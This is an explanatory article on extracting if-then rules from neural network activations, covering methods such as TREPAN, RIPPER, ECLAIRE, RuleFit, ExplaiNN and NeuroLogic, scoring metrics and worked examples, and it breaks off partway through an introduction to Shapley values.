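# Explaining Neural Network Behaviour with Rules and Shapley Values over Activations

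## What is a rule about a network's activations?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a row of medical measurements, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers choose the layout but don't write out the steps. A training procedure adjusts the weights, which set how strongly each unit in one layer affects each unit in the next, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The resulting networks can be very accurate, but they are hard to understand. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives two of the reasons. A typical network at the time had hundreds or thousands of weights (large language models now have billions), and the effect of one input usually depends on the values of the others. Rule extraction tries to make a trained network easier to understand by describing what it does in short if-then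 statements. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988.

Rules for a small enough network are easy to write by hand. Craven's example has five yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ to $x_5$, and one output. The network counts each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, multiplies the inputs by the weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, adds the results, subtracts 9, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. One rule for it is "if $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$, then yes". When these conditions hold, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, because the other two inputs cannot lower it. Without "not $x_5$", the total can fall to −3, so the shorter rule is false. This rule and two others, "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$" and "$x_1$ and $x_3$ and not $x_5$", together describe the network exactly.

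Craven points out that rules can exactly describe any network with discrete inputs and outputs, though the description may be far too long to be useful. For a large network with continuous values, a rule short enough to read is nearly always an approximation. It holds for most inputs, and researchers have to measure how often it does.

### Neurons, features and predicates

Craven's three rules mention only inputs. A rule can also mention what happens between input and output, and that takes some vocabulary.

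At each layer, a network's internal state is a vector, or list of numbers. A neuron is one position in such a vector, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) uses this working definition, which depends on which vector the researcher picks. In that paper's experiments, a neuron is one coordinate of the vector that a multilayer perceptron, a kind of block in a language model, adds to the model's running state. Another study may pick a different vector, so "neuron 7" in two papers may not refer to the same kind of thing.

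Ablation means replacing an activation with a neutral value and running the rest of the network to see whether the output changes. Sovrano and colleagues normally use the neuron's average activation at the same layer and position, estimated from 256 prompts. The ablation has flipped the behaviour if the model's answer changes from correct to wrong, or from wrong to correct.

Neurons make awkward material for rules, because a single one often takes part in representing several things at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that researchers train to rewrite activation vectors in more convenient units. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a common form:

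$$z = \sigma(Ex + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c$$

Here $x$ is the original activation vector of $n$ numbers, and $z$ is a much longer vector of $m$ numbers. The small network learns the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$. The function $\sigma$ can be as simple as setting negative values to zero. Each column of $D$ is a direction in a learned dictionary, and $\hat{x}$ is the sum of those directions, weighted by the entries of $z$, plus the fixed offset $c$. Training rewards both a close match between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and a $z$ with few nonzero entries.

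A feature is one of those $m$ entries, and by this definition it need not mean anything to a person. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, uses the term "interpretable feature" only for a feature whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. Researchers still dispute how often SAEs produce such features.

A predicate is a yes-or-no test on an input or an activation, such as "neuron 7 is above 0.5" or "the first number in the sum is divisible by 3". A rule joins predicates with AND, or joins several of these AND groups with OR, to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The rule learner (the algorithm that searches for rules) must choose a threshold for each test on an activation. Thresholding loses information, since a test for "above 0.5" gives the same result for activations of 0.51 and 5.

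### Three kinds of rule

Suppose a language model is doing sums, which is one of the tasks that Sovrano and colleagues study. Here are three invented rules that all mention neuron 7:

- Activation to output: if neuron 7 is above 0.5 and neuron 12 is at most 0.1, the model's answer is wrong.
- Input to activation: if the first number ends in 0, neuron 7 is above 0.5.
- Input to flip: if the first number is divisible by 3, ablating neuron 7 turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

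Any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false, even though all three are easy to read as "what neuron 7 does".

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a method that learns activation-to-output rules as an intermediate step. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE builds a table with one row per example, one column per neuron, and a last column for the network's prediction. A rule learner then looks for rules that predict the last column from the others. ECLAIRE next learns which inputs make the if-part of each rule true, which is an input-to-activation problem. The final rules map inputs to predictions without referring to neurons.

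Input-to-activation rules also appear on their own. Sovrano and colleagues cite Nikankin and others, who found that a small set of neurons accounts for much of a model's performance on arithmetic. These neurons fire on specific patterns, such as operands ending in 0 or results within a certain range.

To find an input-to-flip rule, the researcher has to intervene in the network. Sovrano and colleagues take examples that the model originally got right (and, separately, examples that it got wrong), ablate one neuron, and record whether each outcome flipped. These results are the target that the rule predicts from properties of the input. Because this method needs a new set of runs for every neuron, it takes much more computation than the other two kinds of rule, which need only activations recorded during ordinary runs.

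One of these claims can be true when another is false. If neurons 7 and 8 both respond to numbers ending in 0, and either is enough for a correct answer, then the input-to-activation rule for neuron 7 is true, but ablating neuron 7 causes no errors because neuron 8 is enough on its own. Similarly, if neuron 7 is more active when the numbers are large, and the model makes more mistakes on large numbers, then neuron 7's activation will predict errors quite well even if it does not help cause them.

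### Opening the network or imitating it

An older division sorts methods by how much they use the network's internals. It goes back to *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), and *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) revisited it. Decompositional methods examine the network's units. In the classic version, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe it, the method extracts rules for every hidden and output unit in terms of the units that feed it, then combines them into rules from inputs to outputs. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules that imitate its input-output behaviour. Eclectic methods are hybrids that examine the units but produce rules only about inputs and outputs.

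TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, is a clear example of the pedagogical approach. It generates new inputs, uses the network as an oracle to classify them, and grows a decision tree (a branching series of tests) from the resulting labels. Because it does not examine the network's internals, it would work just as well on any other opaque classifier. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues object that such methods discard the intermediate representations the network has learned, and they designed ECLAIRE to use them.

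(Craven's thesis has "local" for unit-by-unit extraction and "global" for extraction straight from inputs to outputs. Most later authors use "local" for an explanation of a single prediction, so the older papers need some care.)

The three kinds of rule don't fit neatly into the 1990s scheme. Activation-to-output rules require looking inside the network. An input-to-flip rule doesn't fit any of the scheme's categories very well, because its if-part mentions only inputs and its then-part describes an altered network.

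### Scoring a rule

For example, a researcher might use an activation-to-output rule on two neurons to predict when a model will make an error. The researcher runs the model on 1,000 prompts, and it errs on 100. The rule fires (its if-part is true) on 80 prompts, and the model errs on 60 of those.

| | Model errs | Model does not err | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Rule does not fire | 40 | 880 | 920 |
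| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The four inner cells have standard names: 60 true positives (TP), 20 false positives (FP), 40 false negatives (FN) and 880 true negatives (TN). Most of the usual scores are simple ratios of these:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{60}{80} = 0.75 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{60}{100} = 0.60$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{TP+FP}{\text{all}} = \frac{80}{1000} = 0.08 \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{\text{all}} = \frac{940}{1000} = 0.94$$

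A rule's precision is the share of its firings that are right, and its recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. Its coverage does not depend on whether it is right. Researchers also use "recall" for a different quantity, the share of the real rules or neurons that a search method finds.

When one outcome is rare, a rule's accuracy depends mostly on how seldom it fires. An accuracy of 0.94 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that never fires, and so always predicts "no error", scores 0.90 on the same prompts without identifying a single error. Suppose another rule fires on 200 of the 1,000 prompts, and 90 of those are errors. It finds nine in ten of the errors, but its accuracy is (90 + 790)/1,000 = 0.88, which is lower than that of the rule that never fires.

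The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells in a way that corrects for this:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2 C_1 C_2}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the row totals in the table above (80 and 920), and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the column totals (100 and 900). For the original rule this gives $(60 \cdot 880 - 20 \cdot 40)/\sqrt{80 \cdot 920 \cdot 100 \cdot 900} \approx 0.64$. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for a perfect rule. A rule that fired on 80 random prompts would catch 8 errors on average, and those counts give an MCC of exactly 0 despite an accuracy of about 0.84. For the rule that never fires, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. The rule that finds nine in ten errors gets 0.58, and it seems reasonable that this is a little below the original rule's score and far above that of the rule that never fires.

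Sovrano and colleagues score their rules by MCC for this reason. They count a rule as high-quality if its MCC is at least 0.70 and its coverage is at least 0.5%, so the rule in the example would narrowly fail to qualify. All of these numbers are reliable only if the 1,000 prompts were not used to choose the rule.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A rule that predicts the network's answer can be right in two senses. It can match the truth, or it can match the network. Accuracy measures the match with the truth. Fidelity measures the match with the network, mistakes included, and the formula is the one for accuracy with the network's predictions in place of the true labels:

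$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{examples on which rule and network agree}}{\text{all examples}}$$

Craven and Shavlik report that TREPAN's decision trees were 81.8% accurate on a heart-disease data set and agreed with the networks on 94.1% of test cases. The networks were 84.5% accurate, so the trees reproduced most of the networks' predictions, including some of their errors.

On a data set about promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), the order reverses, and the tree's accuracy (87.6%) is higher than its fidelity (85.7%). The task has only two possible answers, so when the tree and network disagree, exactly one of them is right. Since the networks were 90.6% accurate, the tree must have been right and the network wrong on between 5% and 6% of test cases. These cases make the tree a better classifier but a less faithful description of the network.

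Fidelity is as easy to inflate as accuracy. If a network gives the same answer for 90% of inputs, a rule that always predicts that answer has a fidelity of 0.90.

### Why anyone wants rules

One reason to use rules is that people can read them. Craven and Shavlik argue that designers and users need to understand how a system reaches its decisions before they can trust it, and that a network may have learned a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed. But the rules have to be short to be readable. On a task about protein-coding regions in DNA, an ordinary decision-tree learner produced trees with an average of 155 internal nodes. TREPAN's trees averaged 10 and were slightly more accurate (91.4% against 90.3%).

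A rule is also easy to check. Anyone can write new prompts that satisfy the if-part and see whether the then-part comes true.

A rule can also monitor a model while it is in use. The usual way to detect misuse from a language model's activations is to train a classifier on examples of it, but such a classifier provides no statement that a person could inspect or edit. *GAVEL* (2026) instead proposes explicit rules over activations, which organisations could share and adapt as computer-security teams already do with threat-detection rules. A rule might forbid the model to process concept A, or B together with C, but permit C on its own to avoid false alarms.

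Even a low false-alarm rate can make a rule imprecise when errors are rare. The two-neuron rule above fires on 20 of 900 harmless prompts, or 2.2%. Suppose that in real use the model errs on 10 prompts in 1,000 rather than 100, and that the rule performs exactly as before on each type of prompt. It would then fire on 6 errors and about 22 harmless prompts, and its precision would drop from 0.75 to about 0.21.

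## How does a rule learner find rules in a table of activations?

A rule learner looks for activation-to-output rules in a table of recorded activations, with the network's output as the last column, or target. Rule learners are general-purpose algorithms that work the same way on tables of customers or crops.

Suppose a network takes a patient's measurements as input and outputs "yes" if it classifies the patient as high-risk. The table below has invented numbers for 12 patients and three of the network's neurons, and it is small enough to search by hand.

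| Row | Neuron 7 | Neuron 12 | Neuron 30 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | yes |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | yes |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | no |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | no |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | no |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | no |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | no |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | yes |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | yes |
| 11 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | no |
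| 12 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | no |

A good rule for this table is "if neuron 7 is above 0.5 and neuron 12 is at most 0.1, the output is yes". It matches seven rows, including all five "yes" rows, and is wrong on rows 4 and 12. With three columns, a computer could try every rule. With 10,000 neurons and only one threshold for each, there are about 50 million pairs of tests and 167 billion triples, so practical methods examine only a small fraction of them.

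### RIPPER: grow a rule, then prune it

Cohen (1995) introduced RIPPER in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*. RIPPER builds its rules one at a time, growing each rule on some of the examples and pruning it on the rest. The University of South Florida's *RIPPER* slides give the usual split as two thirds for growing and one third for pruning, so suppose we grow on rows 1 to 8 and prune on rows 9 to 12.

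Growing starts from an empty rule, which fires on every row. RIPPER tries each neuron with each possible threshold and adds the test with the highest information gain. The documentation of Weka, a machine-learning software package, gives the formula:

$$\text{gain} = p\left(\log_2\frac{p}{t} - \log_2\frac{P}{T}\right)$$

Before the new test, the rule fires on $T$ growing rows, of which $P$ are "yes". After it, the rule fires on $t$ rows, of which $p$ are "yes". The gain is high when the test makes the rule more precise and keeps many of the "yes" rows.

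The empty rule fires on eight rows, three of them "yes". Adding "neuron 7 above 0.5" leaves five rows and keeps all three "yes" rows, for a gain of $3(\log_2 \tfrac{3}{5} - \log_2 \tfrac{3}{8}) \approx 2.03$, the highest of any test. The best test to add next is "neuron 12 at most 0.1", with a gain of 0.97. The rule now fires on rows 1 to 4, and only row 4 is wrong. RIPPER keeps growing the rule until it makes no mistakes on the growing rows, so it also adds "neuron 30 above 0.3". This removes row 4 but also row 2, which was a correct "yes".

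Pruning then tries dropping tests from the end of the rule. RIPPER scores each version on the pruning rows by $(p-n)/(p+n)$, where $p$ and $n$ are the numbers of "yes" and "no" rows on which it fires. The full rule fires on one of each (rows 10 and 12) and scores 0. Without the test on neuron 30, it fires on rows 9, 10 and 12 and scores 1/3. With only the test on neuron 7, it fires on all four rows and scores 0 again. RIPPER therefore keeps the first two tests and drops the third, which it had added only to get rid of one odd row. (The pruning rows have now helped to choose the rule, so they can't also serve as held-out data for scoring it.)

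RIPPER next removes the rows that the rule covers and looks for another rule among the rest. In the example it stops, because no "yes" rows are left. On a bigger table it usually needs another reason to stop. One that Weka's documentation gives is description length, the number of bits needed to write down the rules plus the bits needed to list the rows they get wrong. A rule that corrects a single mistake tends to add more bits than it removes. RIPPER stops adding rules when the total is 64 bits above the lowest value so far, then revises the rules in a final pass.

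Cohen reports that RIPPER's running time grows almost in proportion to the number of examples, and that it can handle hundreds of thousands of noisy ones. On 22 of 37 benchmark problems, its error rate was no higher than that of C4.5rules, the standard method of the time.

This search's weakness is that it adds one test at a time. Suppose the output is "yes" when exactly one of two neurons is active. Neither neuron is informative without the other, so there is no basis for choosing either one in the first step.

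### Trees, one layer at a time

A decision tree also chooses one test at a time, but it sorts all the rows into branches instead of growing a single rule. On the table above, a tree might split on neuron 7 at 0.5 and then split the upper branch on neuron 12 at 0.1. Each path from the root to a leaf is an AND of tests, and one path in this tree is the two-test rule that RIPPER found.

ECLAIRE, a method by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, grows such a tree for each hidden layer and then translates its rules into rules about the inputs. To translate the two-test rule, it relabels the seven rows on which the rule fires as "true" and the other five as "false". It then trains a second tree to predict this label from the patients' measurements. If the second tree predicts "true" for patients over 60 with high blood pressure and for diabetic patients over 50, ECLAIRE adds a final rule for each group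 that predicts "yes". When several final rules fire on a new patient, ECLAIRE takes a vote among their predictions.

Two earlier methods, DeepRED and REM-D, work backwards through the network and translate each test in a rule separately. If the tests on neurons 7 and 12 each become ten rules about the previous layer, the rule that combines them becomes 10 × 10 = 100 rules. A rule with five such tests would become 100,000, and the number multiplies again at the next layer. ECLAIRE translates the whole if-part at once, so the numbers of rules add up instead of multiplying.

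The multiplication of rules is an even bigger problem for exact methods. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) works from the weights and produces rules that match the network's prediction on every possible input. A neuron that takes inputs from $p$ others, each described by $n$ rules, can require $n^p$ combinations, which is about 95 trillion for 20 neurons with 5 rules each. *NN2Rules* keeps the input variables in the same order in every rule, which makes combining the lists of rules much faster.

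Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested ECLAIRE on a version of the exactly-one-of-two problem. Each of 1,000 examples had ten numbers, and the right answer was "yes" when exactly one of the first two rounded to 1. A tree trained on the network's answers found no rules and had a fidelity of 53%, roughly the same as guessing. ECLAIRE reached 91.4% with an average of 87 rules. REM-D and the team's version of DeepRED each reached about 88%, but with averages of 3,337 and 9,150 rules. ECLAIRE probably did better than the plain tree because the hidden layers had already combined the two numbers, so a search that tests one value at a time could use single activations.

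Using hidden layers doesn't always improve fidelity. On a task with 26 possible answers (the letters of the alphabet), ECLAIRE's fidelity was 55.7%, lower than the 60.3% of a tree trained directly on the network's answers. With so many answers, each intermediate rule fires on few examples, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that the second tree has too little to learn from. The rule sets also grow with the network and the data. On a particle-physics task with 130,065 training examples, ECLAIRE's fidelity was 94.6%, but it returned about 1,485 rules with an average of 5.8 tests each, which is too many for anyone to read.

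### RuleFit: many candidate rules, few survivors

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) introduces RuleFit, which deals directly with the number of rules and separates the search for rules from the choice among them.

The first step fits a large collection of small trees, often by boosting, in which each new tree concentrates on what the earlier ones got wrong. RuleFit then takes the trees apart. As *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble* (2023) describes it, the path from the root to each node becomes a candidate rule, so a path that stops halfway down a tree counts as well as one that ends at a leaf. The two-split tree above yields four candidates:

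- neuron 7 is at most 0.5
- neuron 7 is above 0.5
- neuron 7 is above 0.5 and neuron 12 is at most 0.1
- neuron 7 is above 0.5 and neuron 12 is above 0.1

The second step gives each candidate a weight. Write $r_k(x) = 1$ if rule $k$ fires on input $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. RuleFit chooses the weights $a_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\Big(y_i,\; a_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k r_k(x_i)\Big) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} |a_k|$$

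The first part measures how badly the weighted sum of rules predicts the targets $y_i$, using a loss function $L$. The second part, the LASSO penalty, adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the rules' weights. If giving a rule a little weight would reduce the loss by less than it increases the penalty, the rule's best weight is exactly zero and it drops out of the model.

For the small table, we use squared error as the loss, code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and set $\lambda = 1$. Only the third candidate rule gets a nonzero weight, and the model is $0.10 + 0.54\,r_3(x)$. It predicts 0.64 when the rule fires and 0.10 when it doesn't. The penalty makes these predictions closer together than the actual shares of "yes", which are 0.71 and 0. If $\lambda$ is above about 4.2, this rule's weight is zero too.

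RuleFit's result takes some interpreting. Several rules can fire at once, and the prediction is the sum of their weights, so a single rule cannot be read in isolation as it can with RIPPER. The choice among similar rules can also be unstable. When two neurons fire on nearly the same inputs, the LASSO may keep a rule about one and drop the equivalent rule about the other, and a slightly different sample could reverse this. A dropped neuron may therefore be just as closely related to the output as one that stayed. (Researchers have also used Shapley values to guide RuleFit.)

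### Mining groups of neurons without a target

All the methods so far search for rules about one chosen column. Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, instead look for groups of neurons in different layers that fire together, without choosing a target column. Their algorithm, ExplaiNN, finds rules of the form $X \rightarrow Y$, where $X$ is a set of neurons in one layer and $Y$ is a set in another. This means that when the neurons in $X$ are active, those in $Y$ usually are too. One of the layers can be the output layer, in which case the rules connect groups of classes with groups of neurons.

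ExplaiNN has no target, so it uses description length to decide which rules are worth having. In the small table, neuron 7 is active, meaning above 0.5, in nine of the 12 rows. Suppose neuron 51, in the next layer, is active in eight of those nine rows and no others. Recording which rows activate neuron 51 means picking out 8 rows from 12, which takes $\log_2\binom{12}{8} \approx 9.0$ bits. If neuron 7's rows are already recorded, the choice is 8 from 9, which takes 3.2 bits. The rule saves 5.8 bits, which may be less than it takes to write the rule down. In a table of 1,200 rows with the same proportions, the rule would save about 650 bits and would clearly be worth having.

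ExplaiNN starts with no rules, adds the ones that save the most bits, and merges rules whose if-parts are similar. Activations are noisy, so a rule may require only some of the neurons in its if-part to be active. The if-part is an OR if one active neuron is enough, and an AND if all of them must be active.

Fischer and colleagues first tested ExplaiNN on artificial tables of 10,000 rows in which they had hidden up to 500 rules. It recovered most of them and returned no redundant ones. On image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, it found up to 3,000 rules and took up to six hours. One rule connected seven dog breeds, including pugs and Pekinese, with five neurons near the output. Images generated to activate all five neurons together showed the flat faces of these breeds, but images generated for the individual neurons showed little that was recognisable.

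They also tested whether the network uses the neurons in their rules. For each class, they set the weights from the rule's neurons to that class to zero. The network's accuracy on the class usually fell to zero, whereas removing the same number of random weights did far less damage. This is evidence that the network uses the neurons in the rules, but random weights are a weak baseline. Removing the largest weights into a class, which can be found without rule mining, would also do a lot of damage.

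### What a threshold loses

Every method in this section turns activations into yes-or-no tests, but the methods choose thresholds differently. RIPPER and decision trees try the values in the data and keep the one that best separates the target. ExplaiNN uses zero for every neuron, a natural choice for networks that set negative values to zero. Fischer and colleagues accept that thresholding at zero discards some information that later layers may use.

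The lost information matters most when a network adds activations together. Suppose the output is "yes" when neurons 7 and 8 sum to more than 1. The rule "both are above 0.5" is always right when it applies, but it misses an input with activations of 0.9 and 0.3. A second rule, "neuron 7 is above 0.8 and neuron 8 is above 0.2", catches that input but misses others. On a graph with one neuron on each axis, the true boundary is a diagonal line, while each rule's boundary is a right-angled corner. Approximating the diagonal closely takes many rules, whose corners form a staircase, even though the network calculates the sum with one addition.

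Thresholds also look more exact than they are. In the small table, neuron 7 is never between 0.5 and 0.6, so the tests "above 0.5" and "above 0.59" fit equally well. But a new patient with an activation of 0.55 would pass the first test and fail the second.

### NeuroLogic

In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) try to make rule extraction work on Transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. Their method, NeuroLogic, works on any single layer and reduces the number of columns before looking for rules.

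It begins by scoring each neuron for each class $c$ (each possible answer). For a threshold $t$, the score is

$$\text{Purity}(t) = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : z(x) \ge t\}|}{|X_c|} + \frac{|\{x \in X_{\neg c} : z(x) < t\}|}{|X_{\neg c}|}$$

where $z(x)$ is the neuron's activation, $X_c$ is the set of inputs in the class, and $X_{\neg c}$ is the set of all other inputs. The first fraction is the share of the class at or above the threshold, and the second is the share of everything else below it. A perfect neuron scores 2. A threshold so low that every input passes scores 1, so a score near 1 means that the neuron is of no use for that class. NeuroLogic takes the best threshold for each neuron and keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest purity. Geng and colleagues call the resulting tests hidden predicates.

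For "yes" in the small table, neuron 7 has a purity of 1 + 3/7 ≈ 1.43 with a threshold of 0.6. Neuron 12 improves the rule that RIPPER found, but it scores at most 1 here because every test has the form "at least $t$" and neuron 12 is informative about "yes" only when it is low. It scores 1.43 for "no", so NeuroLogic could use it there. A neuron that is informative only in combination with another would score close to 1 for both classes, and NeuroLogic would discard it before searching for rules.

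NeuroLogic next records which predicates are true for each input in the class. Each distinct pattern becomes an AND of predicates and their negations, and an OR joins the patterns into one rule. Suppose $k = 2$ and the predicates for "yes" are "neuron 7 is at least 0.6" and "neuron 30 is at least 0.6". Neuron 7 reaches 0.6 on all five "yes" rows and neuron 30 on three, so the rule is "(7 and 30) or (7 and not 30)", which simplifies to "7". With 15 predicates there can be up to 32,768 patterns, so NeuroLogic fits a decision tree to get a shorter set of rules from them.

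These rules still refer to neurons, so the last step, grounding, connects their predicates to inputs. For ordinary data tables, a decision tree predicts when each predicate is true, much as in ECLAIRE. For text, NeuroLogic masks one word at a time. If masking "sad" makes a predicate false, the predicate depends on that word in that sentence, and NeuroLogic records the word and its position, such as near the end of the sentence or after the verb.

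Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with ECLAIRE and with CGXplain, a 2023 method by Hemker, Shams and Jamnik. The XOR task is to tell whether exactly one of two conditions holds. The two MB tasks are to predict breast-tumour types, mainly from gene activity, and the MAGIC task is to separate gamma rays from background particles in telescope data. Each cell gives fidelity and the average number of rules.

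| Task | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4%, 87 rules | 92.4%, 3.6 rules | 90.3%, 10.8 rules |
| MB-ER | 94.7%, 48.3 rules | 94.7%, 5.9 rules | 92.7%, 5.8 rules |
| MB-HIST | 89.4%, 30 rules | 89.1%, 5.2 rules | 92.0%, 3.6 rules |
| MAGIC | 87.4%, 392 rules | 91.5%, 7.4 rules | 90.8%, 6 rules |

NeuroLogic and CGXplain both return far fewer rules than ECLAIRE with similar fidelity, and CGXplain's fidelity is higher than NeuroLogic's on three of the four tasks. NeuroLogic's clearest advantage over the other two is speed. On MB-ER it took 6 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for ECLAIRE and 463 for CGXplain.

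Geng and colleagues' further claim, that NeuroLogic's individual rules are much shorter, doesn't hold for ECLAIRE. They list ECLAIRE's average rule length on MB-ER as 137.6 tests, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report 2.84. ECLAIRE found about 48.4 rules, and 48.4 × 2.84 is about 137.5, so the larger figure appears to be the total for the whole rule set. The same multiplication explains the figures for the other three tasks. NeuroLogic's figure of 3.7 must be an average, because 5.8 rules would have more than 3.7 tests in total. So NeuroLogic's rules on MB-ER are slightly longer than ECLAIRE's, although its rule set is much shorter.

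The main NeuroLogic experiment used DistilBERT, a Transformer language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters, to label Twitter posts as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. NeuroLogic kept 15 neurons per class in each layer. Rules from the first layer were right about 39% of the time, and accuracy rose with every layer, reaching 80.58% at the sixth, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. The sixth-layer rule set had 114 rules for the four emotions, each with about four to six tests.

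Matching the model's accuracy is impressive for rules this short, but the sixth layer is the last one before the model picks its answer. By then the network has mostly separated the emotions, and the rules use that separation. The rules' fidelity, or how often they agree with the model, is also unknown, because Geng and colleagues report only accuracy for the layer-by-layer Transformer results. The rules and the model are each wrong on about 19% of posts, and if they were never wrong on the same post, they would disagree on nearly 39%.

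Grounding partly shows what changes between layers. For the highest-scoring sadness rule, the important words in the first two layers were mostly ones like "the", "i" and "of". Words such as "sad" and "depression" became common in the middle layers and dominated the last two. When used to detect sad posts, the grounded words had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.50, compared with 0.30 for a standard dictionary of emotion words. The word lists, which are the part people can understand, therefore seem to lack most of what makes the neuron rules accurate.

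### Why large models strain these methods

Larger models have more columns, and the number of possible rules grows much faster than the number of columns. Fischer and colleagues point out that two layers with $m$ and $n$ neurons allow $2^m \times 2^n$ rules, before counting the possible sets of rules. ExplaiNN's shortcuts let it handle several thousand neurons at a time, though not a whole large network. Other recent work uses much smaller networks. *ActiMine-GNN*, by Raj and Mileo, combines pattern mining with shallow trees to explain networks that classify molecules and have 20 neurons per layer. A wider search also tests more rules that fit only by chance.

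Rules also get longer. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar approach, VisionLogic, to the last layer of four ImageNet classifiers. In ResNet, explaining a single image took 9.5 predicates on average, and explaining a class took 567. In Swin, a Transformer, the averages were 54 and 1,227, and a list of 1,227 predicates isn't much easier to understand than the layer it describes. Even with explanations this long, VisionLogic agreed with the networks on only 62% to 72% of images.

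The rules are long partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. VisionLogic's predicate 1878 in ResNet was true for both foxes' ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. A rule that uses it to recognise foxes needs another test to exclude churches, and that test may also be true for unrelated things. The problem seems to get worse in the deeper layers of language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers a 2023 method that describes each neuron by the word sequences that activate it, and reports that the precision and recall of these descriptions were high in early layers and fell gradually in later ones.

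One way around these limits is to start with columns that people can already interpret. Parise and Mac Namee (2025), in *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations*, ran a version of RIPPER on an image classifier whose units each compare parts of a photograph with a stored example patch. A rule can then be shown as a few pictures of bird plumage. For ten bird species, they obtained 71 rules, averaging 2.4 tests each, that agreed with the network on 70% of held-out images. There were only about 80 of these images, so the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower.

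Another approach uses the network's calculations to choose which neurons to examine. *WASD* (2026) searches a language model for neurons whose activations are sufficient for a particular output. For each prompt, it records how active each neuron is and how much it contributes to the score of the word the model produces. A very active neuron can contribute almost nothing, which a table of activations alone doesn't show. Ablation would also show this, and Sovrano and colleagues reduce the computation it requires by ablating neurons in groups.

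## How do Shapley values divide credit among neurons?

Ablating neurons one at a time can miss an important neuron if another neuron does the same job. Shapley values address this by averaging what a neuron adds to many different combinations of the others.

Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. A cooperative game consists of $n$ players and a payoff function $v$, which gives a number $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ (any subset of the players). The empty coalition has a payoff of 0. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in payoff when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all $n!$ possible orders:

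$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who join before player $i$ in that order.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game with three players. Players 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25.

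| Order of joining | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2, then 3 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| 1, then 3, then 2 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| 2, then 1, then 3 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| 2, then 3, then 1 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| 3, then 1, then 2 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| 3, then 2, then 1 | 2 | 9 | 14 |
| Average | 5.33 | 8.33 | 11.33 |

In the last order, player 3 earns 14 alone, player 2 raises the total to 23, and player 1 raises it to 25. Player 1's average contribution is below the 7 it earns alone because it adds only 2 when both others are already there.

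### The four axioms

Shapley values have four properties, usually called axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of the full team.
- Null player: a player that never changes the payoff gets 0.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
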